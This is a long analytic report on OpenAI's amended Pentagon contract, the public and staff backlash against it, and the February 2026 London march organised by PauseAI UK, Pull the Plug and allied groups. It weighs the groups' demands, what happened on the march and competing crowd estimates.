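Saturday's contract extract restricted only the use of Americans' "private information". Axios pointed out that this left out data bought from brokers. The amended text forbids the Pentagon to use the AI "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal information bought commercially.

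OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the company's services without a new agreement. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mulligan listed three of these agencies: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

The wording Altman posted did not mention autonomous weapons. Bullock, the lawyer who had doubted the original weapons clause, called the amendment "a significant improvement" regarding surveillance but said it "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to".

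Other experts thought even the surveillance terms were weak, mainly because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US agencies that spy on foreigners also sweep up Americans' data, which they call "incidental collection" and regard as legal. A ban on intentional surveillance might not touch this, as The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) explained. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even count compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". (Carson co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds.)

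Carson also did not believe that the contract excluded intelligence agencies. He may be wrong, but the exclusion does not appear in either of the clauses OpenAI published. It also may not cover US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, which has shared a chief with the NSA but is not itself an intelligence agency. OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, according to Poulson.

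### What Altman said about it

Altman explained the change in a memo to staff on Monday, which he then posted on X. He wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out on Friday and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He apologized for the timing and the communication but did not say that OpenAI should have turned the work down.

OpenAI seems to have initiated the changes, since Axios's sources said that Altman had approached Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, about reworking the contract. Altman's public reason for the surveillance wording was that "there was so much focus on this". The Pentagon may not have minded much, as one of its officials told Axios that the added language showed the fight "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

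On Tuesday Altman answered employees' questions at a company-wide meeting. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told them, according to a person cited in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's advice about what the technology could do but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. He gave the example of an employee who approved of the strike on Iran and disapproved of the invasion of Venezuela. "You don't get to weigh in on that," he said, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026).

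This is consistent with the red lines, since a supplier can refuse a category of use and still have no say over particular missions. But it would have disappointed anyone who hoped the backlash had made OpenAI more willing to judge what the military did.

Altman also told the meeting that rushing the deal had been a "mistake". QuitGPT's organisers later cited this remark in *Raving Against the Machine* as a sign that public pressure works. The remark is poor evidence of the rally's influence, because Altman had already called the deal "definitely rushed" on Saturday night.

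### Pressure from staff and lawyers

OpenAI's employees had more direct influence over Altman than the protesters did, and some of them objected publicly before the amendment. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X on Monday morning that "i personally don't think this deal was worth it". Nolan reported that nearly 500,000 people viewed the post. Another employee told Gold anonymously that many colleagues accepted that the government needed support against China but thought OpenAI had rushed a contract of this size.

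Other dissent came too late to have caused the change. After Altman announced the new wording, Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, asked for "independent legal counsel" to analyse it. She then reposted legal opinions on both sides, including one that called it "weasel language". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, supported the new terms and said the original ones had left too many questions unanswered about the surveillance AI makes possible. He still thought the public should not have to rely on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies.

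Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned within days of the amendment. According to Michigan Public (2026), she wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits well enough. She called surveillance without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". The amendment had not changed the terms on weapons. OpenAI replied that the agreement made clear its red lines of "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", The American Bazaar reported.

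The effect of the open letter by Google and OpenAI staff is harder to judge. More than 200 people had signed it by Friday 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). OpenAI had not yet announced its deal, so these signers could not have been asking for changes to the contract. They asked both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Most signers did not work for OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that almost 400 were Google employees when the total passed 450, which leaves somewhat more than 50 from OpenAI. The letter did show Altman that some of his staff cared about the red lines, and he told employees on the Thursday that he shared them.

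Lawyers and policy experts probably had the most influence on the amendment's wording. It specifically addressed the objection about purchased data, which Amodei had raised on Thursday and critics had repeated over the weekend. Anthropic had reportedly asked for similar guarantees in its own talks.

### How many users left?

The best-known figure for lost users comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Its report *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9 percent.

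A rise of 295 percent means there were almost four times as many uninstalls on Saturday as on Friday, but Lee did not give Friday's number, so we can't calculate the number of uninstalls on either day. Uninstalling the app also does not cancel a subscription or close an account, and people who remove ChatGPT from their phones can still use it in a browser.

Average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March were about three times the average for the previous 30 days, so the jump was not just an effect of an unusually quiet Friday. But the effect on use looks much smaller. The app's daily users in the United States fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, and some of that may have been the normal weekend dip. Compared with the week before, the number was down only 2 percent. Worldwide, daily use rose 3 percent on Monday. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time,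 by OpenAI's count.

People were angry enough to leave ChatGPT more than 5,000 one-star reviews on the Monday. This is one of the few absolute numbers Lee gave.

Claude gained at the same time. It reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. However, its downloads had already risen 37 percent on Friday, when the main news was Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's deal came only late that night. Some new users may simply have heard of Claude for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

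OpenAI would have known its own figures by Monday. A sudden jump in departures could have worried its executives even if the total was small, but the outside data can't show whether it did.

### What QuitGPT counted

QuitGPT's totals were much larger, but they did not measure cancellations. The table gives the three figures and the actions behind them.

| Claimed total | When | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
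| 1.5 million | 2 March | People who cancelled, shared boycott messages or signed up on the website, according to Farrant |
| 2.5 million | Week of the rally | People who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of their boycott, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* |
| 4.5 million | Later interview with Psst.org | People who "formally joined" through social media and the petition, according to the organisers |

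Any of these totals could include people who shared a post but never used ChatGPT. In its introduction to the interview, Psst.org wrongly said that more than four million people had been mobilised to cancel their subscriptions.

The organisers estimated actual cancellations at just over 200,000, less than a twentieth of the 4.5 million. They did not explain how they reached this number, and Psst.org said it had not verified their figures. They also said uninstalls had risen by almost 600 percent, about twice Sensor Tower's figure for the Saturday. Their claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion is even weaker, because OpenAI was a private company without a daily share price.

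### The contract since March

OpenAI has not updated its statement on the agreement since 2 March, and no later change to the limits on surveillance or weapons is publicly known. In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents that it obtained through a lawsuit. One of them, an OpenAI contract document from 27 February, provides for company engineers to work alongside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the document's entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI said its signed agreement contained the three red lines. The Intercept did not describe any document with the March wording, so outsiders still can't check how the amendment reads in the contract itself.

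Another document had a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that would rarely decline a military request. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed this document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the text was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the clause. The signed version dates from 6 February, so if OpenAI is right, the clause was gone three weeks before protesters first chalked the pavement.

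OpenAI's work for the Pentagon has meanwhile grown. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that on 31 August the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved AI tools for unclassified work.

### How much credit the protesters can take

Nobody with knowledge of the negotiations has publicly said that the chalk influenced them. Axios attributed the amendment to "widespread backlash", without singling out any group. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* credited employees, departing users and, above all, leaks about how OpenAI had negotiated while Anthropic was still in talks. Its view that the leaks mattered most is a reasonable guess.

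The chalk messages mainly asked OpenAI not to help the government spy on Americans, and the company added wording against that in the amendment. But employees, lawyers and customers were asking for the same thing, and none of the recorded chalk messages mentioned purchased data, the main gap the amendment filled. OpenAI did not meet the most concrete chalked demand, "Show the contract". On Tuesday, Mulligan told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

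The chalk may have influenced the contract indirectly, through the staff who walked past it. The message "You must speak up" was on the pavement on Monday morning, when McLaughlin spoke up. There is no evidence that the chalk prompted him, and Gao had already criticised the deal. The chalk also gave reporters a visible sign of a backlash that was otherwise mostly online. That probably added a little to the pressure on Altman, but he would very likely have amended the contract without the chalk.

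## Who organised the London march, and what did they demand?

Five campaign groups organised the London march of 28 February, which they called March Against the Machines. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug took the lead, joined by three smaller groups: Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies; Mad Youth Organise, which campaigns on young people's mental health; and Blaksox. The London groups kept the demands they already had, whereas the San Francisco rally had mostly drawn individuals with assorted complaints about AI.

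People could sign up for the march through PauseAI, which asked the heads of AI companies for a promise on its page, or through Pull the Plug, which used its page to ask the British government for citizens' assemblies. The coalition's joint statement included both demands. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the groups wanted AI "made safe, and democratically controlled by the public", and asked for binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research (work on the most capable models).

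### Where the groups came from

PauseAI began in 2023 and says it is active in more than 14 countries. Joseph Miller directs the British branch, with Matilda da Rui as his deputy, and they hosted its sign-up page. Their main worry is AI that does not exist yet. In a press release on the day of the march, PauseAI (2026) quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of a standard AI textbook, as saying that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". Russell added that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence, but the release did not cite a survey for this.

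Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* The group is concerned with AI already in use. On its sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, it wrote that unchecked technology was stripping people's lives of "creativity, security, connection, and a livable future", and blamed a few companies.

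Assemble also came out of the climate movement. Roger Hallam, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, started it with a small group of Just Stop Oil activists in March 2024, Waging Nonviolence (2025) reported. It has no policies on climate or AI. Its members think the British system of government cannot deal with such problems, and they want assemblies of ordinary people to take over much of the decision-making. In 2025 Assemble tried to get Your Party, a new left-wing party, to build its founding conference around such assemblies, but the party dropped the plan in October. Assemble co-founder Bertie Coyle then said of any other interested organisation, "we're willing to work with them." The London march gave Assemble another chance to promote citizen assemblies.

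Less is known about Blaksox, which an Extinction Rebellion text lists among the organisers. Salleh (2026) forwarded that text to a mailing list in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*. Real Media, which spelled the group's name "Black Sox", said it works for global equity for Africa and the Global South. Blaksox is not known to have made a separate demand for the march. The organisers told Transformer that they had support from Global Action Plan, an environmental group that coordinated demonstrations against data centres around Britain the same weekend.

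### Why PauseAI asked for a conditional promise

If OpenAI decided its next model was too dangerous and stopped work on it, Google and Anthropic would carry on. OpenAI would start to lose customers, investors and researchers to them, and somebody would probably build the dangerous model anyway, so stopping would do very little for safety.

PauseAI wrote in its *Theory of Change* that it does not expect any single company or country to pause, because there is too much money and power to gain from being first. It therefore wants an international treaty, and points to the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some company heads describe the same pressure. Real Media quoted Elon Musk as saying, "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't."

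The demand at the march was designed so that no company would have to pause first. PauseAI asked the chief executive of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", which would take effect only if every other company and country paused at the same time and independent auditors monitored them all to make sure they kept to a treaty. A chief executive who agrees gives up nothing today, because the company carries on as before if even one important rival refuses. If everyone agrees and the monitoring works, they can all stop without falling behind.

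This only helps if the companies would rather all stop than all race. A company that expects to win may prefer to race, whatever its chief executive says about the dangers. PauseAI replied that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a statement warning of a severe risk to humanity, so by their own account they had a reason to want everyone to stop.

The auditors would have the hardest job, and PauseAI's demand did not specify what they should look for. They would at least have to establish that nobody was training a model more capable than the existing ones, openly or in a secret government project. Campaigners think this is feasible because frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, whose supply chain runs through very few companies. Inspectors could count the chips and watch the data centres. It would be harder to catch a company that improved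 an old model by less intensive methods, or that trained a new one on chips it had officially bought to serve customers. The parties would also have to agree where the frontier begins, and revise that definition as the technology changed.

### What Hassabis said

PauseAI told its supporters, "So one down, two to go!" Of the three leading companies, it considered Google DeepMind won because of an answer by the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

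At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. Robert Wright transcribed the interview in his NonZero newsletter, which the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes at length.

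He then said he had long hoped that, as artificial general intelligence came close, scientists would collaborate on something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and do "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". Under that plan, scientists would finish the technology carefully, with philosophers, economists and social scientists involved, whereas PauseAI wants frontier development to stop until somebody knows how to make it safe. A person could support both proposals, one after the other.

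Hassabis and PauseAI held very similar views on the need for everyone to take part. He said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He did not mention auditors.

PauseAI's claim that he "would support" a pause in principle is therefore a fair reading, if a generous one. It turned a soft yes to an interviewer's hypothetical question into a settled position. The campaigners were asking Sam Altman and Dario Amodei for a public statement, and Hassabis had not quite made one either. (His later views support PauseAI's reading, since in July he proposed a US standards body and a possible coordinated slowdown, as Semafor reported.)

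### Is the promise worth anything?

Wright called Hassabis's statement "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other companies to agree any time soon. The same objection applies to the whole demand. The conditions make the promise easy to give, but they may never be met, so a chief executive can win praise from safety campaigners and go on building exactly as before. Even if the conditions were met, a remark to a journalist would not bind the company, its board or its next chief executive.

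The organisers called a chief executive's public support for a pause the first step towards a binding treaty, and did not present that support as binding in itself. They did not explain how one would lead to the other, but it plausibly could. Governments considering a treaty would expect the industry to fight it, and a company whose chief executive had publicly backed a pause would find it awkward to do so. Officials would also no longer have the excuse that the companies could never accept a treaty.

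Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI internationally after twelve years in the AI industry, has given a more tactical defence. Fournes wrote that a movement needs "one clear, concrete, defensible demand to cohere around", and that the real product of PauseAI's work is a large group of people who understand the catastrophic risks. Those people could also help win other policies, such as an international agency or limits on particular uses. On this view, it helps that the promise is easy to make, because a small movement has some chance of winning it. PauseAI told supporters that Altman and Amodei "should only need a bit more pressure".

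This seems a reasonable answer for a group of PauseAI's size, but the difficult part is getting the United States and China to accept inspectors in each other's data centres, and the promise from three chief executives would make that little easier.

PauseAI also criticised the British government. It said in its press release that ministers had promised to make AI safety a priority but had produced no new law and had not even opened a consultation.

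### Pulling the plug on what?

Pull the Plug says it wants to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI". "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI," the group wrote in its *About Us*, though some accounts took its name as a call to halt AI applications.

The formal demand would allow any amount of AI, provided that the public had decided on it, though some marchers probably did want AI switched off. The demand is easy to mistake for a call to switch AI off, because a placard is too short to explain the difference. PauseAI's own press release described its partner as a group "focusing on halting societal harms from current AI products", which a hurried reader could take to mean halting the products themselves.

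In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the group who joined the march made the same distinction. She saw the march as a request for a pause long enough "for people to decide together what we are building", and wrote that many in the crowd could imagine AI tools that expand human creativity. Her main question was who would control the infrastructure.

She also criticised QuitGPT's boycott, which was spreading that weekend. She argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had defence deals, so there was "no clean option", and that individuals could not "shop their way out of this structural problem". She was right about the defence deals, but she overstated her case by claiming that none of these companies' power depends on subscriptions, which bring in a good deal of money.

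### Assemblies chosen by lot

Pull the Plug wanted the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and then carry out what they decided. Organisers of such assemblies typically invite a large random sample of households, then choose members at random from those who accept, weighting the selection so that the members match the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. This random selection is called sortition. The members hear and question experts who disagree, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. Supporters think that people with no election to win and enough time to learn will decide more sensibly than politicians under pressure from lobbyists.

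Assemble had already tried a version of this. Byline Times (2025) reported that around 100 people met in London for three days in July 2025 as Assemble's House of the People, and heard from speakers including the economist Richard Murphy and Greenpeace's head of policy, Doug Parr. They worked through demands from local assemblies and turned them into a People's Charter. Only some of the members were chosen by lot and communities nominated the rest, so the group was less representative than a random sample. The assembly that Assemble ran after the march was even less representative, since its members were people who had come to a protest about AI.

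Others in Britain had already proposed a citizens' assembly on AI. Connected by Data's *UK Coalition for Public Deliberation on AI* (2024) proposed holding a national one before March 2025. A University of Edinburgh report also recommended one, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Like Pull the Plug later, a petition to Parliament asked the government to hold an assembly and enact all its recommendations. The petition closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Petitions need 10,000 signatures to receive a government reply.

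Pull the Plug asked for more than most proposals for citizens' assemblies do, because it wanted the decisions to be binding. Ministers can easily hold an assembly and then ignore its report. Under a binding arrangement, the government and Parliament would have to agree in advance to pass laws they had not seen. Transformer wrote that climate and economic campaigns had often asked for citizens' assemblies and had "rarely made much headway", and that assemblies on AI might struggle for influence when neither Britain nor the United States had passed even basic regulation. If the government listens to industry lobbyists instead, Pull the Plug's fallback is to set up its own assembly, which could get publicity but could not bind anybody.

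A reader commenting on Waging Nonviolence's article about Assemble also doubted the method itself, because members chosen by lot answer to nobody and the most confident talkers may end up leading the rest. Some people in the AI safety movement argued that the public shouldn't be trusted with AI because much of it has been badly wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. This objection is weaker, because the hearings with experts are meant to address that problem. Members may still get things wrong, but they will have spent days on the subject, which is more than most voters have and quite possibly more than most members of Parliament.

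Pull the Plug could fairly claim that the public shares its priorities. Real Media cited a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains and speed. That result does not show how many of them would want a group of a hundred people to make the decision.

### The misery tax

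Mad Youth Organise wanted money. It grew out of Just Treatment, a patients' campaign group, and launched in February 2025 with protests at the offices of Meta, Shell and the Priory, a private mental health company. One of its activists told the socialist group rs21, in an interview titled *Mad Youth Organise*, that earlier campaigns had treated mental health as an individual, non-political matter. Mad Youth Organise instead blames poor mental health on social conditions, and on large corporations in particular.

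It proposes a "misery tax" of 4 percent on the British revenues of technology companies with worldwide revenues above £500 million, according to Huck's *Activists hack London billboards to call out big tech harm*. The money would go to mental health services for young people. Huck reported that more than 500,000 children were waiting for such help from the National Health Service.

A company with £1 billion of revenue in Britain would owe £40 million a year under the tax, whether or not it made a profit. Taxing revenue appeals to a group that regards these companies as "notorious tax avoiders", because a multinational can shift profits abroad much more easily than it can hide sales. Britain has had a similar tax, the digital services tax, since 2020, with the same £500 million threshold and a rate of 2 percent, so the proposal is less radical than its name suggests. The activist who spoke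 to rs21 thought the new tax would be "barely a scratch" for the companies.

The tax has more to do with social media than with AI. Mad Youth Organise developed it as an alternative to banning under-16s from social media. The group thinks companies should have to make their platforms safer, according to NSUN (2026), a mental health network that hosted it at a meeting. But Meta and Google are among the largest companies in both industries, and both had offices on the route of the march. OpenAI would also be big enough to pay the tax.

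### Extinction or present harms?

AI campaigners have long been split between those who worry about human extinction and those who worry about what AI is doing now, such as taking artists' work or replacing their jobs. Each side has often seen the other as a distraction.

The first group believes that the policies that might prevent extinction are drastic, and that nobody will support them without understanding what superintelligence would mean. If a protest is mostly about data centres and chatbots, the public may conclude that regulating them would solve the problem, while the AI race continues. Several people in the AI safety movement had similar misgivings about the London march. Miller partly answered them by keeping PauseAI's name, demand and sign-up page separate from Pull the Plug's.

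Other critics think talk of extinction helps the companies by making their products sound very powerful. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, one marcher complained of "AI hype" and "doomer" rhetoric from the speakers and organisers, and called this "the worst possible popular front".

The demands could also diverge in practice. A citizens' assembly might hear from experts and vote for faster development, in which case PauseAI would presumably still ask for a pause. A global pause on frontier models would leave existing chatbots on sale and do little for an illustrator whose work had already been used to train one. A British assembly could bind a California company only in what it did in Britain, so it could not by itself deliver the pause PauseAI wants.

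Lurken nonetheless told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that people did not have to choose between them. She thought the two sides needed to come together to have any effect. PauseAI made much the same case on its sign-up page, saying that groups with different concerns would "make all our voices louder" by marching together. Neither group had to give anything up, because they could do this without agreeing on a manifesto. Both also wanted to stop a few companies from deciding alone how fast AI should develop, though PauseAI would hand much of that power to an international treaty and Pull the Plug to a panel of citizens.

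Both groups could also expect a much larger crowd together than either was likely to draw alone. PauseAI's previous London protest, in the summer of 2025, had attracted only a few dozen people.

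## What happened on the London march?

On Saturday 28 February the marchers met outside OpenAI's London office on Pentonville Road. They walked to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, stopped for speeches at each, and ended at a church hall in Bloomsbury. PauseAI had promised a legal, nonviolent and "family-friendly" march arranged with the police. Nobody who wrote about the day mentioned arrests or violence.

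Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, described the walk in the most detail. He wrote for the Spectator, a conservative British magazine, and mocked nearly everything he saw. According to him, the marchers deliberately took over a bus lane, slowed a number 73 bus to a crawl and then blocked three lanes of traffic near Euston Road, where for a few minutes they held up an ambulance that had its siren on. Transformer also reported that the march briefly stopped traffic on a major road, but did not mention the ambulance. A cyclist playing Daft Punk rode at the back, probably on the cycle rickshaw that Evans saw carrying the loudspeakers. Diners in an upmarket burger restaurant stopped eating to stare.

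A host named Lydia warmed up the crowd at each stop. Outside Meta, she asked the marchers whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they answered with a loud "no!" each time. Six security guards in red uniforms had lined up across the entrance, while their chief took photographs and talked on his phone. At DeepMind, guards ordered the marchers back from the entrance, and one made Evans move six inches, although he thought the marchers were standing in a public area.

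### Chants and placards

Some chants were about extinction ("Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!") and others were about the companies or their products. "Stop the slop!" referred to low-quality AI-generated text and pictures. Evans found "It's not too late to regulate" so repetitive that he accused the host of turning the marchers into robots.

He also heard a student of about 19 start the chant "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die", and the crowd took it up enthusiastically. Another marcher remembered suggesting "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI", but thought it had caught on only a little. Evans may have misheard the same chant, though he placed it earlier on the route.

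In the most contentious chant, marchers told chief executives and "techbros" to get "back in the basement". PauseAI UK's volunteers later argued at length in their group chat about whether "techbro" was a useful word or just an insult, and those against using it seem to have won.

One marcher estimated that about half the placards were in PauseAI's orange and black, with messages such as "If you can't steer, don't race". Roughly a third were Pull the Plug's, some showing only a sad-looking electrical socket. The rest were homemade, and several were obscene.

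### What the speakers talked about

Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI internationally, spoke outside DeepMind and argued for the coalition. He listed the concerns that had brought people there, including safety, labour, democracy and art, and told the crowd, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." He said that when so many different people agree on that, "maybe it's time to listen."

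His argument is somewhat persuasive, since people with unrelated complaints are less likely to all make the same mistake. But they may mean different things by "slowing down".

Real Media reported that Fournes now encourages whistleblowers and wants the public to see work in AI as antisocial. He did not expect lobbying to persuade the companies, which fits his view that PauseAI's demand is mainly a way to build a movement.

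Rachael Kent, a senior lecturer at King's College London, talked about corporate power. She had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, worth £1.5 billion to 36 million customers, and cited it as proof that "even tech monopolies are not above the law". Transformer noted that her speech hardly touched on AI. Real Media gave more attention to her comments on information. She said platforms earn money from attention, so their algorithms spread false health claims that attract it, and people who distrust vaccines or experiment on their own bodies reach millions of users. Kent wanted the government to fund regulators to audit those algorithms and to punish companies that cause harm. Evans remembered a talk about shrinking attention spans and wrote that everyone got bored and began chatting during it.

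One marcher didn't see why monopolies were relevant, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had one. That was true of chatbots, but Kent's argument applied well enough to Meta and Google, which were also on the route. A regulator that could inspect a social media algorithm would also have some of the staff and legal powers it needed to inspect an AI model.

Tom Stoneham, a philosophy professor at the University of York, said that Ofgem, the British energy regulator, had announced requests for 50 gigawatts of additional power for about 140 new data centres. He said the country's demand had peaked at 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that February. On these figures, the data centres would more than double the peak.

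That is an upper limit, and the real figure will probably be much lower. Developers can ask for a grid connection long before they have the money or permission to build, and many such projects are never built. But Real Media pointed out that a long queue of data centres with priority could still hold up wind and solar projects that are also waiting for a connection.

Stoneham was probably also the "energy guru" whom Evans heard outside DeepMind, predicting that automation would lead to more fossil fuels and more nuclear power. The crowd booed both. Evans compared them to cavemen howling at an eclipse, and at least one marcher who was worried about AI also disliked the hostility to nuclear power. Reactors emit very little carbon dioxide, so an objection to them has to rest on something else, such as cost or safety. (Real Media mentioned the ageing reactor at Hartlepool, which inspectors had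 put under special measures the year before after a series of incidents.)

Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, compared AI to the first nuclear weapons and said that states "can choose coordination over competition". Outside Google, another speaker praised Merlin, an app that identifies birds by their song. The praise fits the organisers' claim that they were not against technology, despite the name March Against the Machines. A keen birdwatcher in the crowd was appalled, because he thought people should learn birdsong from old cassettes and the old men in bird hides.

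### Why people came

Data centres came up most often. Transformer's reporter and the volunteer who wrote about the march for Extinction Rebellion UK both heard about them, and about water use, throughout the day. Transformer had no particular reason to notice environmental worries, as a climate campaigner might.

Many marchers were worried about their work. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came together, and one of them had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She said AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". One of her friends feared a time when nobody would need to make such work, and they talked about a "crushing of creativity" that would affect everybody. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer met teachers, programmers and writers with similar fears for their livelihoods. Others told her that AI was being introduced in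 workplaces, schools and public services before anyone had asked whether people wanted it.

A lawyer in his thirties saw the march passing, started walking beside her and asked what her biggest fears were. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but these seemed hard to explain to a stranger, so she told him about the electricity and water that data centres use. He then admitted that he was worried about his job, because he drafted legal documents with AI every day and "it writes better than me sometimes".

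Like her, other people who had a minute to talk to a reporter may have picked the concern that was easiest to explain, so surveillance or extinction may have mattered to more of them than said so.

Several marchers told Transformer that most uses of AI were frivolous, such as making memes, and that relying on it might weaken people's ability to think. They doubted that the benefits would ever outweigh the drawbacks. Andy, a musician, suggested a licensing scheme under which the authorities would allow only legitimate uses. This would be far stricter than anything the organisers asked for, because somebody would have to approve each use in advance.

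Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, joined the march because he was worried about human extinction. "I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity," he said. He doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but was alarmed at how fast they had improved. He said his main worry was being turned into a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything in the world, including people, to make more of them.

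### The assembly in the church hall

Pull the Plug's sign-up form had promised free food and hot drinks at St George the Martyr Church in Queen Square, followed by a discussion of what kind of world with AI people wanted. The food was vegan, and Evans saw only plates of steamed rice. He wrote that he was surprised the marchers bothered to eat, since "most of them can't wait to die".

People sat in small groups at about a dozen tables. At each table, a facilitator asked what worried them about AI and what they thought should be done. Each group then chose someone to report to the room, and at the end one person summarised all the reports. Some speakers spoke for a long time because nobody signalled them to stop.

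At one table, three people were mostly worried about extinction and three about other things. Their spokesperson mentioned extinction first and then a long list of other concerns, as did the final summary for the whole room. Unlike a vote, a list like this doesn't show whether half the table shared a concern or only one person mentioned it.

Another table reported that everyone there agreed users should be able to hide the AI chat buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. This was a smaller matter than human extinction, which the afternoon had begun with, but a company could act on it.

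One marcher objected that the meeting defeated the point of a citizens' assembly because the participants were protesters, not a representative sample of the population. They had also heard only one side, from speakers such as Kent and Stoneham.

One reply was that assemblies have benefits besides representing the population. People who discuss a subject after a protest may understand and remember it better. They also meet each other, which makes them more likely to come back, and talking face to face is probably healthier than arguing online. People who enjoy a small assembly may also be more willing to support a national one.

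These are good reasons to hold a meeting, but none of them justifies treating the results as the public's opinion. The organisers mostly avoided doing that. PauseAI called it a "citizens' assembly-style gathering", and its invitation had said only that people would reflect on how AI made them feel and how to make it better. Real Media reported that the discussion produced a strategy for Pull the Plug to promote over the following months, which is reasonable work for a group's own supporters. But at least one participant left thinking that the summary would somehow go to the government.

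### How many people marched?

Estimates ranged from 100 to "thousands", partly because people counted at different times.

| Estimate | Who gave it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Evans | The opening rally on Pentonville Road |
| A couple of hundred | Real Media | People who went to the companies' offices |
| Nearly 300 | Extinction Rebellion text forwarded by Salleh | The gathering outside OpenAI |
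| More than 300 | PauseAI | The march |
| 300 | Transformer | The largest number at one time |
| 500 | Pull the Plug, as reported by Transformer | Everyone over the whole day, including the assembly |
| "Thousands" | Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer | The march |

Evans's figure and the one in the forwarded text are for the same place, so both can be right only if he counted early and many people came late. Otherwise, he may have guessed low. PauseAI's figure hardly changed afterwards, and its British branch wrote of "around 300" in *One year of PauseAI UK*.

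Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is harder to assess. A total for the day should be higher than the number at the busiest moment, but people who came only to the assembly can't account for most of the gap. If the other tables were about the size of the one with six people, there were 70 or 80 people in the hall, and most of them had presumably marched. Even if none had, the total would reach 500 only if another 130 or so people joined or left along the route and missed the peak. This is possible on a Saturday in central London, but Pull the Plug is not known to have explained how it got the number.

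The best estimate is that about 300 people were on the march at its peak. Extinction Rebellion's own text gives nearly 300. The volunteer's figure of "thousands" is wrong. No other estimate is close to it, and she was walking near the front with the stewards, where she could not easily have seen how long the march was.

### Was it the largest AI protest yet?

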